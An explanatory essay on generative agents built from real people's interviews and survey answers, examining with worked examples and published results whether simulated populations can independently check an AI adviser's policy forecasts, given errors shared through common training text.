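# Generative agents built from interviews with real people, and whether they can check an AI adviser independently

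## How an agent is built from one person, and why it might be used to check advice

A generative agent is a language model that answers questions or makes choices in the role of a person. The idea drew wide attention in 2023, when researchers filled a small game world resembling *The Sims* with characters that a language model controlled. Those characters were invented, but some researchers have since based agents on real people. They give the model a long interview or a set of survey answers from someone, then compare the model's answers with that person's own. Many papers call such an agent a "digital twin". A simulated population is a group of hundreds or thousands of agents whose answers a researcher adds up as if they came from a sample of people.

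Companies already use simulated populations for market research. Using them to check the advice of another AI system, the adviser, which recommends a policy or strategy, is less tested. This is difficult because the adviser and the simulated people may have learned what people are like from the same text.

### What the model brings to the part

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of mostly human writing. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give a higher probability to the words that came next. Predicting well requires information about grammar, facts, and what different people tend to say. For example, a letter to a local newspaper that opens with the writer's thirty years in the same house will probably continue differently from one that opens with a rent increase.

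*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a model at this stage as a mixture of speakers. The training text comes from many people with different beliefs, moods and goals, and the data doesn't label them. The model's prediction is in effect an average over the speakers who might have produced the text so far, weighted by how well each fits it, so text that narrows down the speaker shifts the average.

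Developers then train the model further to play one character, the helpful "AI Assistant" that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines. This makes the model less suited to simulating people. Developers want a consistent voice and similar answers to the same prompt, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that training for these removes the earlier model's flexibility to take on whatever personality the context suggested.

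The base model is the language model before it receives any information about the person it will imitate. An anchored agent is the same model instructed to answer as one specific real person and given that person's interview, survey answers or both. The usual method does not change the model itself. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) explains that the full interview transcript goes into the prompt (the text that the model processes before it responds), along with an instruction to imitate the interviewee. A thousand anchored agents are therefore one model run a thousand times, each time with a different person's words placed before the question.

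### The ladder of inputs

Varying how much information the prompt contains lets researchers see what each kind adds. With no information about anyone, the model answers as a generic agent. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) calls this an "empty persona". A demographic agent gets only facts such as age, sex, race, education and party. A more detailed prompt contains a short self-description, in which the person describes their background and personality in a paragraph.

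A survey history holds much more information about a person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset made for building these agents, with the answers of over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. Before researchers score an agent on a survey question, they have to remove that question from the history, or the agent could copy the answer.

The richest single input is an interview. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, with topics ranging from the person's life story to arrests in the family, and improvised follow-up questions. The average transcript was 6,491 words long. The agents given the most information have both the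 interview and the survey answers in their prompt.

Sometimes the transcript already contains the answer, perhaps in reply to a question on another subject. Otherwise the model has to infer it from what the person said. In an example from Park and colleagues, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model can infer that a full-time student is unlikely to have a workplace supervisor. The participant's enrollment comes from the interview, but the link between studying and not having a supervisor comes from the base model. Much of the disagreement over anchored agents is about how far such links can be trusted.

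### Why policy advice is hard to grade

Suppose a city wants more housing and is considering two zoning reforms. The fourplex plan would let owners build up to four homes on any residential lot. The station plan would allow six-storey apartment buildings within a ten-minute walk of a rail station and leave the zoning on most streets unchanged. An AI adviser recommends the station plan, predicting that fewer homeowners will oppose it and that it will produce more homes. Before the council votes, its planning staff describe both plans to 1,000 anchored agents built from interviews with residents. They ask each agent which plan it supports, whether it would speak against either one at a hearing and, if the resident owns a lot, whether it would build. Suppose 620 of the agents prefer the station plan.

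It is hard to tell afterwards whether the adviser was right. If the council adopts the station plan, nobody will observe what the fourplex plan would have done in the same city over the same years. If rents then fall, the cause may be the reform, or it may be that a large employer left town.

Researchers who want an answer key for policy questions have to select their cases carefully. He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested language models on 40 past policies, and included only cases in which a peer-reviewed study had isolated the effect with a randomised trial or a comparable design, such as comparing people just above and just below an eligibility cut-off. One city's zoning reform offers no such comparison unless somebody plans for it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) graded forecasts about five policy events connected with Weibo's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Even with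 daily records, its answer key depended partly on a statistical model and a judgement call. The model used data from before each event to estimate how much activity there would have been without the policy. The study then counted any difference of up to 20% as "stable", a threshold set after looking at how the cases divided.

A simulated population seems to avoid this problem, because the staff can put both plans to it. They can even show the same agent each plan with no memory of the other, which is impossible with a living resident. The gap between the two sets of answers estimates a treatment effect, the difference that an experimental change makes to people's answers or choices. Agents are also cheap. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, estimates that an ordinary survey costs $20,000 and takes four weeks. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins"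 replace human respondents?*, estimate that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview in response to a pollster's calls and texts.

The council could pay for a survey for a single zoning vote. Agents become more attractive when an adviser makes recommendations faster than anyone can survey people about them.

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used an exercise similar to the zoning one, presenting policy announcements from Canada's national AI strategy to simulated adults with different skills. Each agent gave a first reaction, then rated on six-point scales how much it supported the policy, how effective the policy would be, and how likely the policy was to benefit the persona directly. The agents also suggested changes.

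Such ratings are easy to collect but hard to validate. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the problem to older social simulations, in which many simple simulated individuals followed rules written by a programmer. Those simulations were also meant to show how policies might play out, and critics complained that they reflected the modeller's assumptions more than real behaviour. The paper's review of newer simulations that run on language models found that many studies relied solely on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed believable.

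### The worry about circular checking

The adviser's forecast that homeowners will put up with apartment blocks near stations came largely from its training text, as did most of what the agents' base model contains about homeowners. If that text gives a lot of space to planners and columnists who favour building near stations, and very little to residents who never write about zoning, the adviser and the agents will both overestimate support for the station plan. The 620 agents' agreement with the adviser will then look like independent confirmation, even though it comes largely from the same skewed text.

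Shared error is the part of a simulated population's error that varies with the adviser's error from question to question. Asking 10,000 agents instead of 1,000 does not reduce it. Leakage, a separate problem, occurs when the base model's training text already contained the answer, for instance in a published poll about the same reform. A correct answer to such a question is little evidence of how well the agent will answer a new one.

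One of He's cases shows how a check could go wrong. When day-care centres introduced fines for late pickup, lateness went up, and the usual explanation is that the fine turned a moral obligation into something parents could pay for. He asked four models about this in five ways, one deliberately misleading, and only 39% of the answers were correct. Taking the majority of ten answers helped little, raising accuracy from 69% to 71.9% on the counter-intuitive cases where the models had to predict the direction of an effect.

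An adviser that is wrong about fines would recommend them, and simulated parents running on the same model might well promise to be on time. He questioned the models directly, though, and not as anchored agents, so the test doesn't show whether a parent's interview would have corrected the mistake. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of those counter-intuitive cases right and GPT-4.1 only 43.2%, so a better model makes fewer such errors. The value of the check depends on whether the adviser and the agents still get the same questions wrong.

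The adviser and the residents may share more than training text. If one model does both jobs, the adviser is its assistant character and each resident is another character played with the same weights. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the assistant, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model represents human characters and the assistant in overlapping ways. This evidence concerns traits and habits, and beliefs about housing may behave differently. Still, it would be rash to assume that a model playing a resident answers independently of what it would say as an adviser.

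### How to score an agent

Researchers score an agent by comparing its answers with the real person's, but people are not perfectly consistent. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, about two weeks apart. The participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, which is called their retest agreement.

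Normalised accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's own retest agreement. Agents with an interview matched 69.4% of the participants' answers, so their normalised accuracy is 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%. (The Stanford HAI brief reports 85%, from an earlier analysis of the same interviews.)

Giving every participant the sample's most common answer takes no knowledge of any individual, and it matches 59.3% of answers, which is a normalised accuracy of 75%. The interview agents close about half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose a resident has an 80% chance of answering yes to a question on any given day. Her answers on two different days agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an agent that always says yes matches her 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118%.

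Many studies instead report correlations, which can be calculated in two different ways. Suppose 1,000 residents and their agents rate the station plan and 149 other proposals from 1 to 6. Correlation across people on one question compares the 1,000 pairs of ratings for the station plan. It is high when the agents of residents who like the plan rate it higher than the agents of residents who dislike it. Correlation across questions for one person compares one resident's 150 ratings with her agent's. It is high when the agent ranks the proposals roughly as she does. Even a generic agent with no information about individual residents can achieve this, since nearly everyone prefers mended potholes to higher bus fares, but it could not tell residents apart on the station plan.

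Neither correlation is enough to answer the council's question, because adding one point to every agent's rating of the station plan would leave the correlation across people unchanged but might flip the simulated majority. Agents can also get the overall spread of answers about right while failing to replicate the individuals behind them. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found this when they interviewed office workers and had an agent for each of them evaluate new AI product concepts. They described the agents as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise". Such agents might be good enough for a council choosing between two plans, but not for one that wants to know which neighbourhoods would object.

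### Who builds simulated populations

Simile is the best-funded company in the field. Joon Sung Park founded it with Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, two Stanford co-authors of the interview study, and with Lainie Yallen. According to a New York Times report reprinted as The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), Simile announced $200 million in new funding at a $2 billion valuation on July 30, 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million. CVS Health, whose venture arm is an investor, used 400,000 agents to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront are also clients, and Simile's website carries endorsements from executives at the drinks company Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú. Most of this work is market research, but Simile's *The Simulation Company* also lists rehearsing earnings calls,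 modelling the outcomes of lawsuits and testing policy changes.

Simile reports an accuracy of 85% to 99%, depending on the scenario and the population. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*, notes that these are the company's own figures and that the premise is contested. The figures cannot be compared with the 87% above because they come without a stated measure of accuracy. Simile charges more for larger panels, although a larger panel does not reduce shared error. Its competitors include Aaru, Artificial Societies, Helm and Rehearsals, and *Twin-2K-500* lists ten more firms that sell insights from simulated respondents, including the polling company Ipsos.

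### Three views of what the agents are worth

The hope is that anchoring an agent in a real person's interview supplies independent information. A private two-hour account of someone's life is not in the adviser's training text, so whatever it adds to an answer comes from a source the adviser lacks. The main evidence comes from Park and colleagues, whose agents matched 69.4% of people's survey answers when they had an interview and 60.4% when they had only demographic facts. Four of the researchers have a financial stake in the company Simile, though they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

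Sceptics think the base model still determines most of an agent's answers, because a transcript covers only so much and the rest comes from the model's training. They think an interview may make the agents' errors smaller but leave them in the same direction as the adviser's. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports five systematic distortions in such agents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

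Others hold that the agents are usable only with new answers from real people. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe agents that Gallup and Simile have built from interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's survey panel. Gallup is checking the agents against real respondents and will not use them for its published population estimates. Rectification, a more formal version of this approach, measures how simulated answers differ from those of a small sample of real people and uses the differences to correct the simulated results. In the zoning case, the planning staff might ask 100 of the 1,000 residents about both plans, compare their answers with their agents' answers, and use the difference to correct the simulated total before comparing it with the adviser's forecast.

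## What independence from the adviser would mean

Some of the mistakes that the council's 1,000 agents make are about individual residents, and these largely cancel when the staff add up the answers. A mistake that every agent makes about the station plan doesn't cancel, and the adviser may well share it. A little algebra shows that as a simulated population grows, its errors follow the adviser's errors more closely.

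### Common and personal error

Write the error of agent i on question q as

b_q + d_iq

The common error, b_q, is the average error of all the agents on that question. The personal error, d_iq, is the rest of an individual agent's error. Suppose the residents' average rating of the station plan is 3.4 on a six-point scale and their agents' average is 3.7, so b_q is 0.3. One resident gives the plan a 2 and her agent gives it a 4. The agent's error is 2 points, of which 0.3 is common and 1.7 is personal, perhaps because her interview didn't cover the parking on her street.

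Assume that personal errors are independent from one resident to the next. (Errors that a whole group of agents makes, say those playing older homeowners, break this assumption, and their average effect counts towards b_q.) Averaging N agents leaves b_q as it was, since every agent has the same one. The variance of an average of N independent errors is 1/N of the variance of a single one. Across many questions, then,

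variance of the average error = var(b) + var(d)/N

More agents shrink only the last term, and no number of them brings the variance below var(b).

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, split errors in the same way for 15 small open models, using 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The error common to all of a model's answers to a question made up a median of 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Three rounds of debate among copies of a model cut the spread of their answers by 93% but barely changed the common error. However, these copies all worked from the same prompt, so averaging could remove only the randomness of sampling. Anchored agents have much larger personal errors, so averaging over the first hundred or so agents helps a great deal.

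Now let a_q be the adviser's error on the same question, and r the correlation between a_q and b_q across questions. If r were zero, the agents could all be wrong together and still be wrong independently of the adviser. Personal errors, by assumption, have nothing to do with the adviser, so the covariance between the simulation's average error and the adviser's comes from b_q alone and equals r × sd(b) × sd(a), where sd is the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two errors gives

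correlation with the adviser's error = r × sd(b) / √(var(b) + var(d)/N)

The denominator falls as N grows, so the correlation rises towards r. The table uses sd(b) = 0.16, sd(d) = 0.8 and r = 0.7. Errors are measured in standard deviations of people's real answers so that questions with different scales are comparable.

| Number of agents | Typical error of their average | Correlation with the adviser's error |
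|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

A single agent's large personal error hides the common error, making the agent seem almost independent of the adviser. With 25 agents, personal and common errors contribute equally to the variance. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 improves accuracy slightly, and going to 10,000 would improve it very little further.

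The inputs are rough. The 0.16 is the average gap Park and colleagues found between real and simulated means for agents with both an interview and survey answers. The 0.8 is derived from two of their other figures. Those agents' answers had 0.87 times the spread of the participants' own, and on questions with ordered answers, the agents' and participants' answers correlated at 0.64. Together these imply a personal error variance of 1 + 0.87² − 2 × 0.87 × 0.64, or about 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. The 0.7 is an assumption, but a plausible one, because *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models.

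Large errors about individuals have little effect on a city-wide total, but they limit what else the staff can learn. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined 12 experimental comparisons from *Twin-2K-500*. Even where agents reproduced the average effect, they gave almost no information about which people differed from the average in their experimental group (median correlation 0.028).

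Some common error may also cancel when the council compares its two plans. If the agents overrate every proposal for new housing by the same amount, that error doesn't affect the difference between the station plan and the fourplex plan. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured this kind of cancellation in six models that answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The models had 58% of their error variance in common. Of that common part, 65% was the same in every country and so dropped out of comparisons between countries. The average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points to 16.6, because the errors particular to each country remained. The council would be comparing two plans among the same residents, rather than comparing countries, so a bias in favour of building near stations would not cancel.

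### Narrowing and breaking

If interviews halve b_q on every question, sd(b) falls from 0.16 to 0.08. The covariance with the adviser's error also halves, so the correlation between b_q and a_q stays at exactly 0.7. Scaling b_q by any other positive factor would leave the correlation unchanged too. For the average of 1,000 agents, the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.67, but only because the personal error left after averaging is now larger relative to b_q.

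An interview might make an agent's error smaller, make it unrelated to the adviser's error, or do some of both. Comparing agents with real people can't show which.

The common error has two parts: one that moves with the adviser's error, with a standard deviation of 0.112 (0.7 × 0.16), and an unrelated one, with a standard deviation of 0.114. If interviews halve the unrelated part, the common error shrinks to 0.126, but its correlation with the adviser's error rises from 0.7 to 0.89. If they instead halve the part that moves with the adviser's error, the common error shrinks to 0.127 and the correlation falls to 0.44. Researchers who had only the agents' and the people's answers would report almost the same improvement in both cases, although in the first case the simulation has become less independent of the adviser.

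Showing that the agents are independent of the adviser therefore requires the adviser's forecasts for the same questions, alongside the real and simulated answers. It also requires many questions, because the correlation is calculated across questions and adding agents doesn't make up for having too few. With 30 questions, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.85.

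Reducing the error that the adviser and the simulation share would help even if some of it remained. Suppose the adviser overestimates support for the station plan by 0.3 standard deviations, and its errors are typically as large as the simulation's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, the staff should expect the simulation to be too high by 0.21, so a gap of only 0.09 between the forecasts would warn them of the mistake. Halving the shared error on every question would widen the expected gap to about 0.2. If the errors were uncorrelated but the simulation's were still as large, the gap would average 0.3, though the simulation's own error would make it larger or smaller in any particular case.

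A simulation with very small errors would therefore reveal a bad forecast even if those errors were perfectly correlated with the adviser's. How much the correlation matters in practice depends on how large the errors are.

### How many respondents a simulation is worth

One way to judge the size of an error is to ask how small a survey of real people would do equally well. The average of n randomly chosen people misses the population average by a typical 1/√n standard deviations. Setting the square of that, 1/n, equal to the square of the simulation's bias gives

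equivalent respondents = 1 / bias²

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* found that *Twin-2K-500*'s participants and their agents differed by an average of 0.352 standard deviations, which makes the simulation worth about 8 respondents (the paper rounds this to 10). In the study by Park and colleagues, the gap was 0.31 standard deviations for 1,052 demographic agents, making them worth about 10 respondents, and 0.16 for 1,052 agents with an interview and survey answers, making them worth about 39.

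These equivalents are too high because the published figures are averages of the absolute gaps, and squaring an average gives a smaller number than averaging the squares. For example, gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 average 0.3, whose square is 0.09, but their squares average 0.13. If the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, the equivalents shrink by about a third, to 5, 7 and 25.

The three numbers also don't form a scale, and only the 10 and the 39 are directly comparable. The 8 is for agents with a long survey history, and the 10 is for demographic agents. The agents with survey histories have the lower number because they were tested on different questions, from 19 new studies, while Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey. The two studies also used different base models.

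*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) is the main published work on the question. It compares a language model to a call centre where a person picked at random from a hidden pool of real people answers each query. Repeated queries give a more exact estimate of the pool's average opinion, but reveal nothing about anyone outside the pool. The paper measures the model's worth by the number of people in the pool.

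To estimate it, they take survey questions that real people have already answered and, for each question, put an interval around the average of the first k simulated answers. When k is small, the interval is wide and usually contains the real result. As k grows, the interval narrows around the model's average and starts to exclude the real result. In their illustration, 40% of people would say yes and the model's rate is 60%, and the interval excludes 40% from about 18 simulated answers onward. They look for the largest k at which the intervals still contain the real results as often as they should. Because the method deliberately widens the intervals, they divide this k by the widening factor to get the size of the pool.

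GPT-4o did best of eight models on American opinion questions, where its simulated answers were worth about as much as answers from 58 real people. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to reproduce how many pupils would answer correctly, each model's answers were worth those of about 20 people or fewer. The agents had background profiles of real people but no interviews. The figure of 58 is probably too high, because the experiments used a cautious formula that gives wider intervals than the textbook one, and more simulated answers can be used before a wider interval misses the true value.

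Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) give a harsher estimate in *Synthetic social data*. They drew people at random from the World Values Survey and counted how often their average answer was closer than the simulation's to the population average. One person's answer was closer 47.5% of the time, two people's average 60.8% and sixteen people's over 86%. By this measure, the simulation was more accurate than one respondent but less accurate than two. Its agents were given only age, sex, class, education and country, and the questions covered hardship, living standards and economic views in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States.

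These figures range from under two respondents to 58 and depend a lot on the choice of questions, models and formulas, so none of them would transfer to a zoning vote. The number of agents has little effect on any of them.

Even a correct estimate of how many residents a simulation matches in accuracy would overrate it as a check on an adviser. For example, a random sample of 39 residents, a simulated population and an adviser might each have a typical error of 0.16. The residents' sampling error is unrelated to the adviser's training text, so averaging their answers with the adviser's forecast would reduce the error to 0.11, a cut of 29%. If the simulation's errors had a correlation of 0.7 with the adviser's, averaging those two would reduce the error only to 0.15, a cut of 8%.

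### What agreement is worth

A council will probably care less about averages of forecasts than about whether the simulation agrees with the adviser. Suppose each picks the better of two plans 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%. They therefore agree in 58% of cases, and they are right in 84% of those (49/58). Agreement raises the council's confidence from 70% to 84%, a useful gain from an inexpensive simulation.

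If the simulation instead copies the adviser half the time and judges independently the other half, still with 70% accuracy, both are right in 59.5% of cases and both wrong in 19.5%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 75% of the time. If the simulation always copies the adviser, the chance of being right when they agree stays at 70%, the adviser's own accuracy.

Agreement also becomes more common as it becomes less informative. An independent simulation matches the adviser in 58% of cases, one that copies the adviser half the time matches it in 79%, and one that always copies matches it in 100%. Out of 100 recommendations, 30 are wrong. The independent simulation differs from the adviser on 21 of those, the one that copies half the time on 10 or 11, and the one that always copies on none. A council that judged its simulation by how often it matched the adviser would therefore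 choose the one that detects no errors.

In the real case there is no literal copying, but learning from similar text has the same effect on the council's evidence. High accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined three leading models, each 91% to 93% accurate at judging other models' answers, and found that they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

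Running several simulations and looking for disagreement among them doesn't solve the problem, because disagreement doesn't reveal an error they all make. When Zerhoudi subtracted an estimate of the six models' common error from all their results, the average error fell by a third, but the models disagreed exactly as much as before.

### What an interview can and cannot change

An interview supplies facts about a person, such as whether she owns her home, how she gets to work and whether she has children at the local school. It also supplies the attitudes that came up, such as distrust of the council or regret that her street is no longer quiet. Without the interview, the base model would fill in all this from what is typical of people of her age, sex and party.

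The base model usually has to infer how a person with the facts and attitudes recorded in an interview would react to something new. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the remaining half, roughly, the transcript provided neither, and even the inferences rely on the base model's general knowledge.

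The station plan shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. Suppose that 40% of residents commute by train, and that 70% of train commuters and 40% of everyone else support the plan. True support is then 52%. On its own, the base model overestimates two of these figures, putting train commuters at 60% of residents and support among everyone else at 55%. It therefore predicts 64% support, 12 points too high.

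Interviews correct the first mistake because residents mention how they get to work. The agents now include the right number of train commuters, and simulated support falls to 61%. The other 9 points of error remain because they come from the base model's assumption about how people who don't take the train respond to apartment blocks near stations. An adviser with the same assumption will be wrong in the same direction.

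So interviews could make the agents' errors independent of the adviser's if both were wrong mainly about who lives in the city. If the errors were mainly about how people react, interviews would at best reduce them. People do sometimes describe past reactions in interviews. A resident who says she spent a year fighting a block of flats at the end of her road gives her agent direct evidence of how she might react to the station plan. But an interviewer following a general script about people's lives would hear such a story only by luck.

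## The case that the base model still decides most answers

When a resident's history contains nothing about flats near stations, her agent has to answer from what the base model predicts for people like her. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, published in *Science Advances* in September 2026, is the largest public test of how often that happens. Tianyi Peng of Columbia University and 22 colleagues put new questions to people who already had agents. On average, agents with a long personal history were barely more accurate than an agent with no information about anyone.

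### The people behind the agents

The agents come from *Twin-2K-500*, whose researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, an online panel, in early 2025 and surveyed them in four waves. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave, 2,058 finished all four, each spending almost two and a half hours in total and earning $37. The first three waves contained 500 questions: 279 from personality tests, 85 on cognitive abilities such as numeracy and logic, 34 on economic preferences such as patience and attitude to risk, 14 on demographics, and 88 from a pricing study and replications of 16 well-known experiments on biased judgement. The fourth wave repeated those 88 about two weeks later to measure how consistently people answered them.

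In a first test, the researchers withheld the 88 answers and gave the language model the other 412. They scored each prediction by how far it fell from the person's answer, as a share of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the agent answers 6, the agent is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 83%. The agents averaged 72%, and people answering for the second time averaged 82%. Dividing the agents' score by the people's gives a normalised accuracy of 88%.

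That is close to the 87% from the interview study, but the scoring here is more lenient. Random answers score 59% on the same questions, a normalised accuracy of 72%. The agents scored a little over halfway between random answers and the participants' own consistency. The test also had no generic or demographic agents, so it could not show how much of the improvement came from the personal data.

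### Nineteen new studies

The 2026 test included the missing comparisons. Its co-authors proposed 19 studies from their own fields, on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, news and hiring. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, including how willing someone was to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants took part in at least one study. The researchers then put the same questions to each person's agent, which used GPT-4.1 as its base model and had all 500 of the person's earlier answers in its prompt.

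| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (generic agent) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full-history agents scored 0.119 above random answers, and the generic agent scored 0.105 above. Adding 14 demographic facts raised the score by another 0.012. Adding the remaining 486 answers raised it by only 0.002, which could be chance (p = 0.37). The generic agent does well because the base model contains a lot of information about how people typically answer. That information is useful to a council, but the adviser probably has it already.

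Personal histories made more difference to the correlation across people than to accuracy, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the agents' answers explain only about 4% of the variation among people on a typical outcome. The generic agent's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version. The team registered the correlation measure in advance, but added the accuracy measure and the comparisons with simpler agents while exploring the results.

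*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* uses two imaginary people to explain how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. They have similar demographics, but they rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic agents both answer 3, so each is off by one point. Their full-history agents answer 3 and 5, so each is still off by one point, but the agents now put the two people in the right order. For one of the real outcomes, the correlation similarly rose from 0.105 with demographic agents to 0.555 with full-history agents, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

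In the example, the two people's ratings average 3, as do the demographic agents', but the full-history agents' ratings average 4. Agents that rank people more accurately can therefore give the council a worse estimate of the city's average. In the real data, the full-history agents' average answers differed significantly from people's on 105 of the 164 outcomes.

Correlations were higher than average for questions about personality, conflict and helping others. They were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer sounds more respectable than another. On the latter, the agents tended to give the respectable answer. A zoning vote is political, and some residents may be embarrassed to say that they don't want newcomers on their street. So a council's agents will probably distinguish between residents less well than these averages suggest.

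### The base model as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone expects before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is what they expect after taking it into account. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* treats the base model's range of likely answers as the prior. Adding a person's history to the prompt produces the posterior, the answers of that person's agent. The researchers conclude that the prior keeps too much weight in the agent's answers.

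A simplified version shows what this would mean for the council. Let g be the generic agent's rating of the station plan, and h the rating that a resident's history points to. Her agent answers

w × g + (1 − w) × h

where w is the weight that remains on the base model. Suppose g is 4.5, and the residents' histories point, correctly, to an average of 3.4. If w is 0.5, the agents average 3.95, which is 0.55 too high. If richer histories reduce w to 0.2, they average 3.62, which is 0.22 too high. In both cases the agents' average error is the generic agent's error of 1.1 multiplied by w.

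If w is roughly the same on every question, richer histories shrink every shared error by the same factor, but they don't make the agents more independent of the adviser.

Two measurements support the diagnosis. On average, the full-history agents' answers were closer to the generic agent's (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the people they represented (0.252 away). Their answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

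The narrow spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because sensible guesses made with little information also vary less than real answers do. A forecaster who knew only the residents' ages would predict similar ratings for most of them, since age explains little of what people think about zoning. The narrow spread could therefore mean that the model gives the histories too little weight, or that the histories contain little relevant information. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on their participants' survey answers and demographics, and its predictions had 0.85 times the spread of the real answers. Their best agents' answers varied slightly more, at 0.87 times the real spread.

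The distances are also hard to interpret because people's own answers contain some randomness. When the *Twin-2K-500* participants answered the 88 repeated questions again, their new answers differed from their first ones by an average of 0.18 of the scale. Those were different questions, but the figure suggests that even a perfect agent would be some distance from the person it models, perhaps about as far as these agents were from the generic agent.

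A heavy prior doesn't fully explain the distances either. The generic agent's answers were 0.266 away from the people's. If each history had moved the answer straight towards the person's, a move of 0.175 would have left the agent only 0.091 away. It ended up 0.252 away, so most of the movement was not towards the person's answer. Some of it was the model's randomness, since the same prompt can produce different answers each time. But removing that randomness raised accuracy only to 0.752, so much of the rest was probably wrong guesses about the person.

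To test how much the histories could predict, the team trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on 106 of the outcomes. It used the same 500 answers as the agents but, unlike them, could also learn from other participants' answers to the new question. Even when it trained on 650 participants, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The histories therefore contained little that any method could use to predict these outcomes. A summary about a tenth as long as the full history worked about as well.

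This comparison is also the best argument for the agents, because they needed no answers to the new questions. XGBoost needed answers from about 75 people to match the agents' accuracy, and from about 180 to match them at ranking the other people.

### Stereotypes and uneven accuracy

Some of the wrong guesses may be about whole groups, and those errors would not cancel out in a city-wide total. The full-history agents' answers differed from the demographic agents' by 0.132 of the scale, less than they differed from the generic agent's or the people's. The team interprets this as stereotyping, since only 14 of the 500 answers were demographic. But the two kinds of agent share a base model and those 14 answers, so some similarity is expected. The higher correlation also shows that where they differed, the full history moved the answers in a somewhat useful direction.

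If the base model exaggerates how much older homeowners dislike flats, every older homeowner's agent may make the same mistake. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents in Pew's tests tended to overstate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. A council using such agents might conclude that the station plan divides the city by age when the real division is mild.

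In the 19 studies, agents were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* suggests that some groups may be better represented in the training text. If so, the adviser is likely to misjudge the same groups as the agents, and the council's check on the adviser would be least independent for the groups that most need it.

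### A lean that the adviser may share

The agents were more trusting, public-spirited and comfortable with technology than the people they represented. They were more likely to say that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone, and more favourable to regulating fees and surcharges. They also accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. In the earlier *Twin-2K-500* test, about 45% of participants supported increased deportations, while 74% of their agents opposed them.

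Suppose the city is considering software that would rank applicants for subsidised flats. The adviser recommends it and predicts few complaints, because it underestimates how much people dislike a machine making that choice. If the agents also understate that dislike, they will confirm the forecast, and the council will learn about the objections only after the software is in use.

The 19 studies did not test whether an adviser would lean the same way. The team also chose the examples from 31 broader comparisons after seeing the results. The lean might come from the training text, from later training on people's ratings of the model's answers, or from a developer's standing instructions. An adviser and agents that run on the same model would share the first two.

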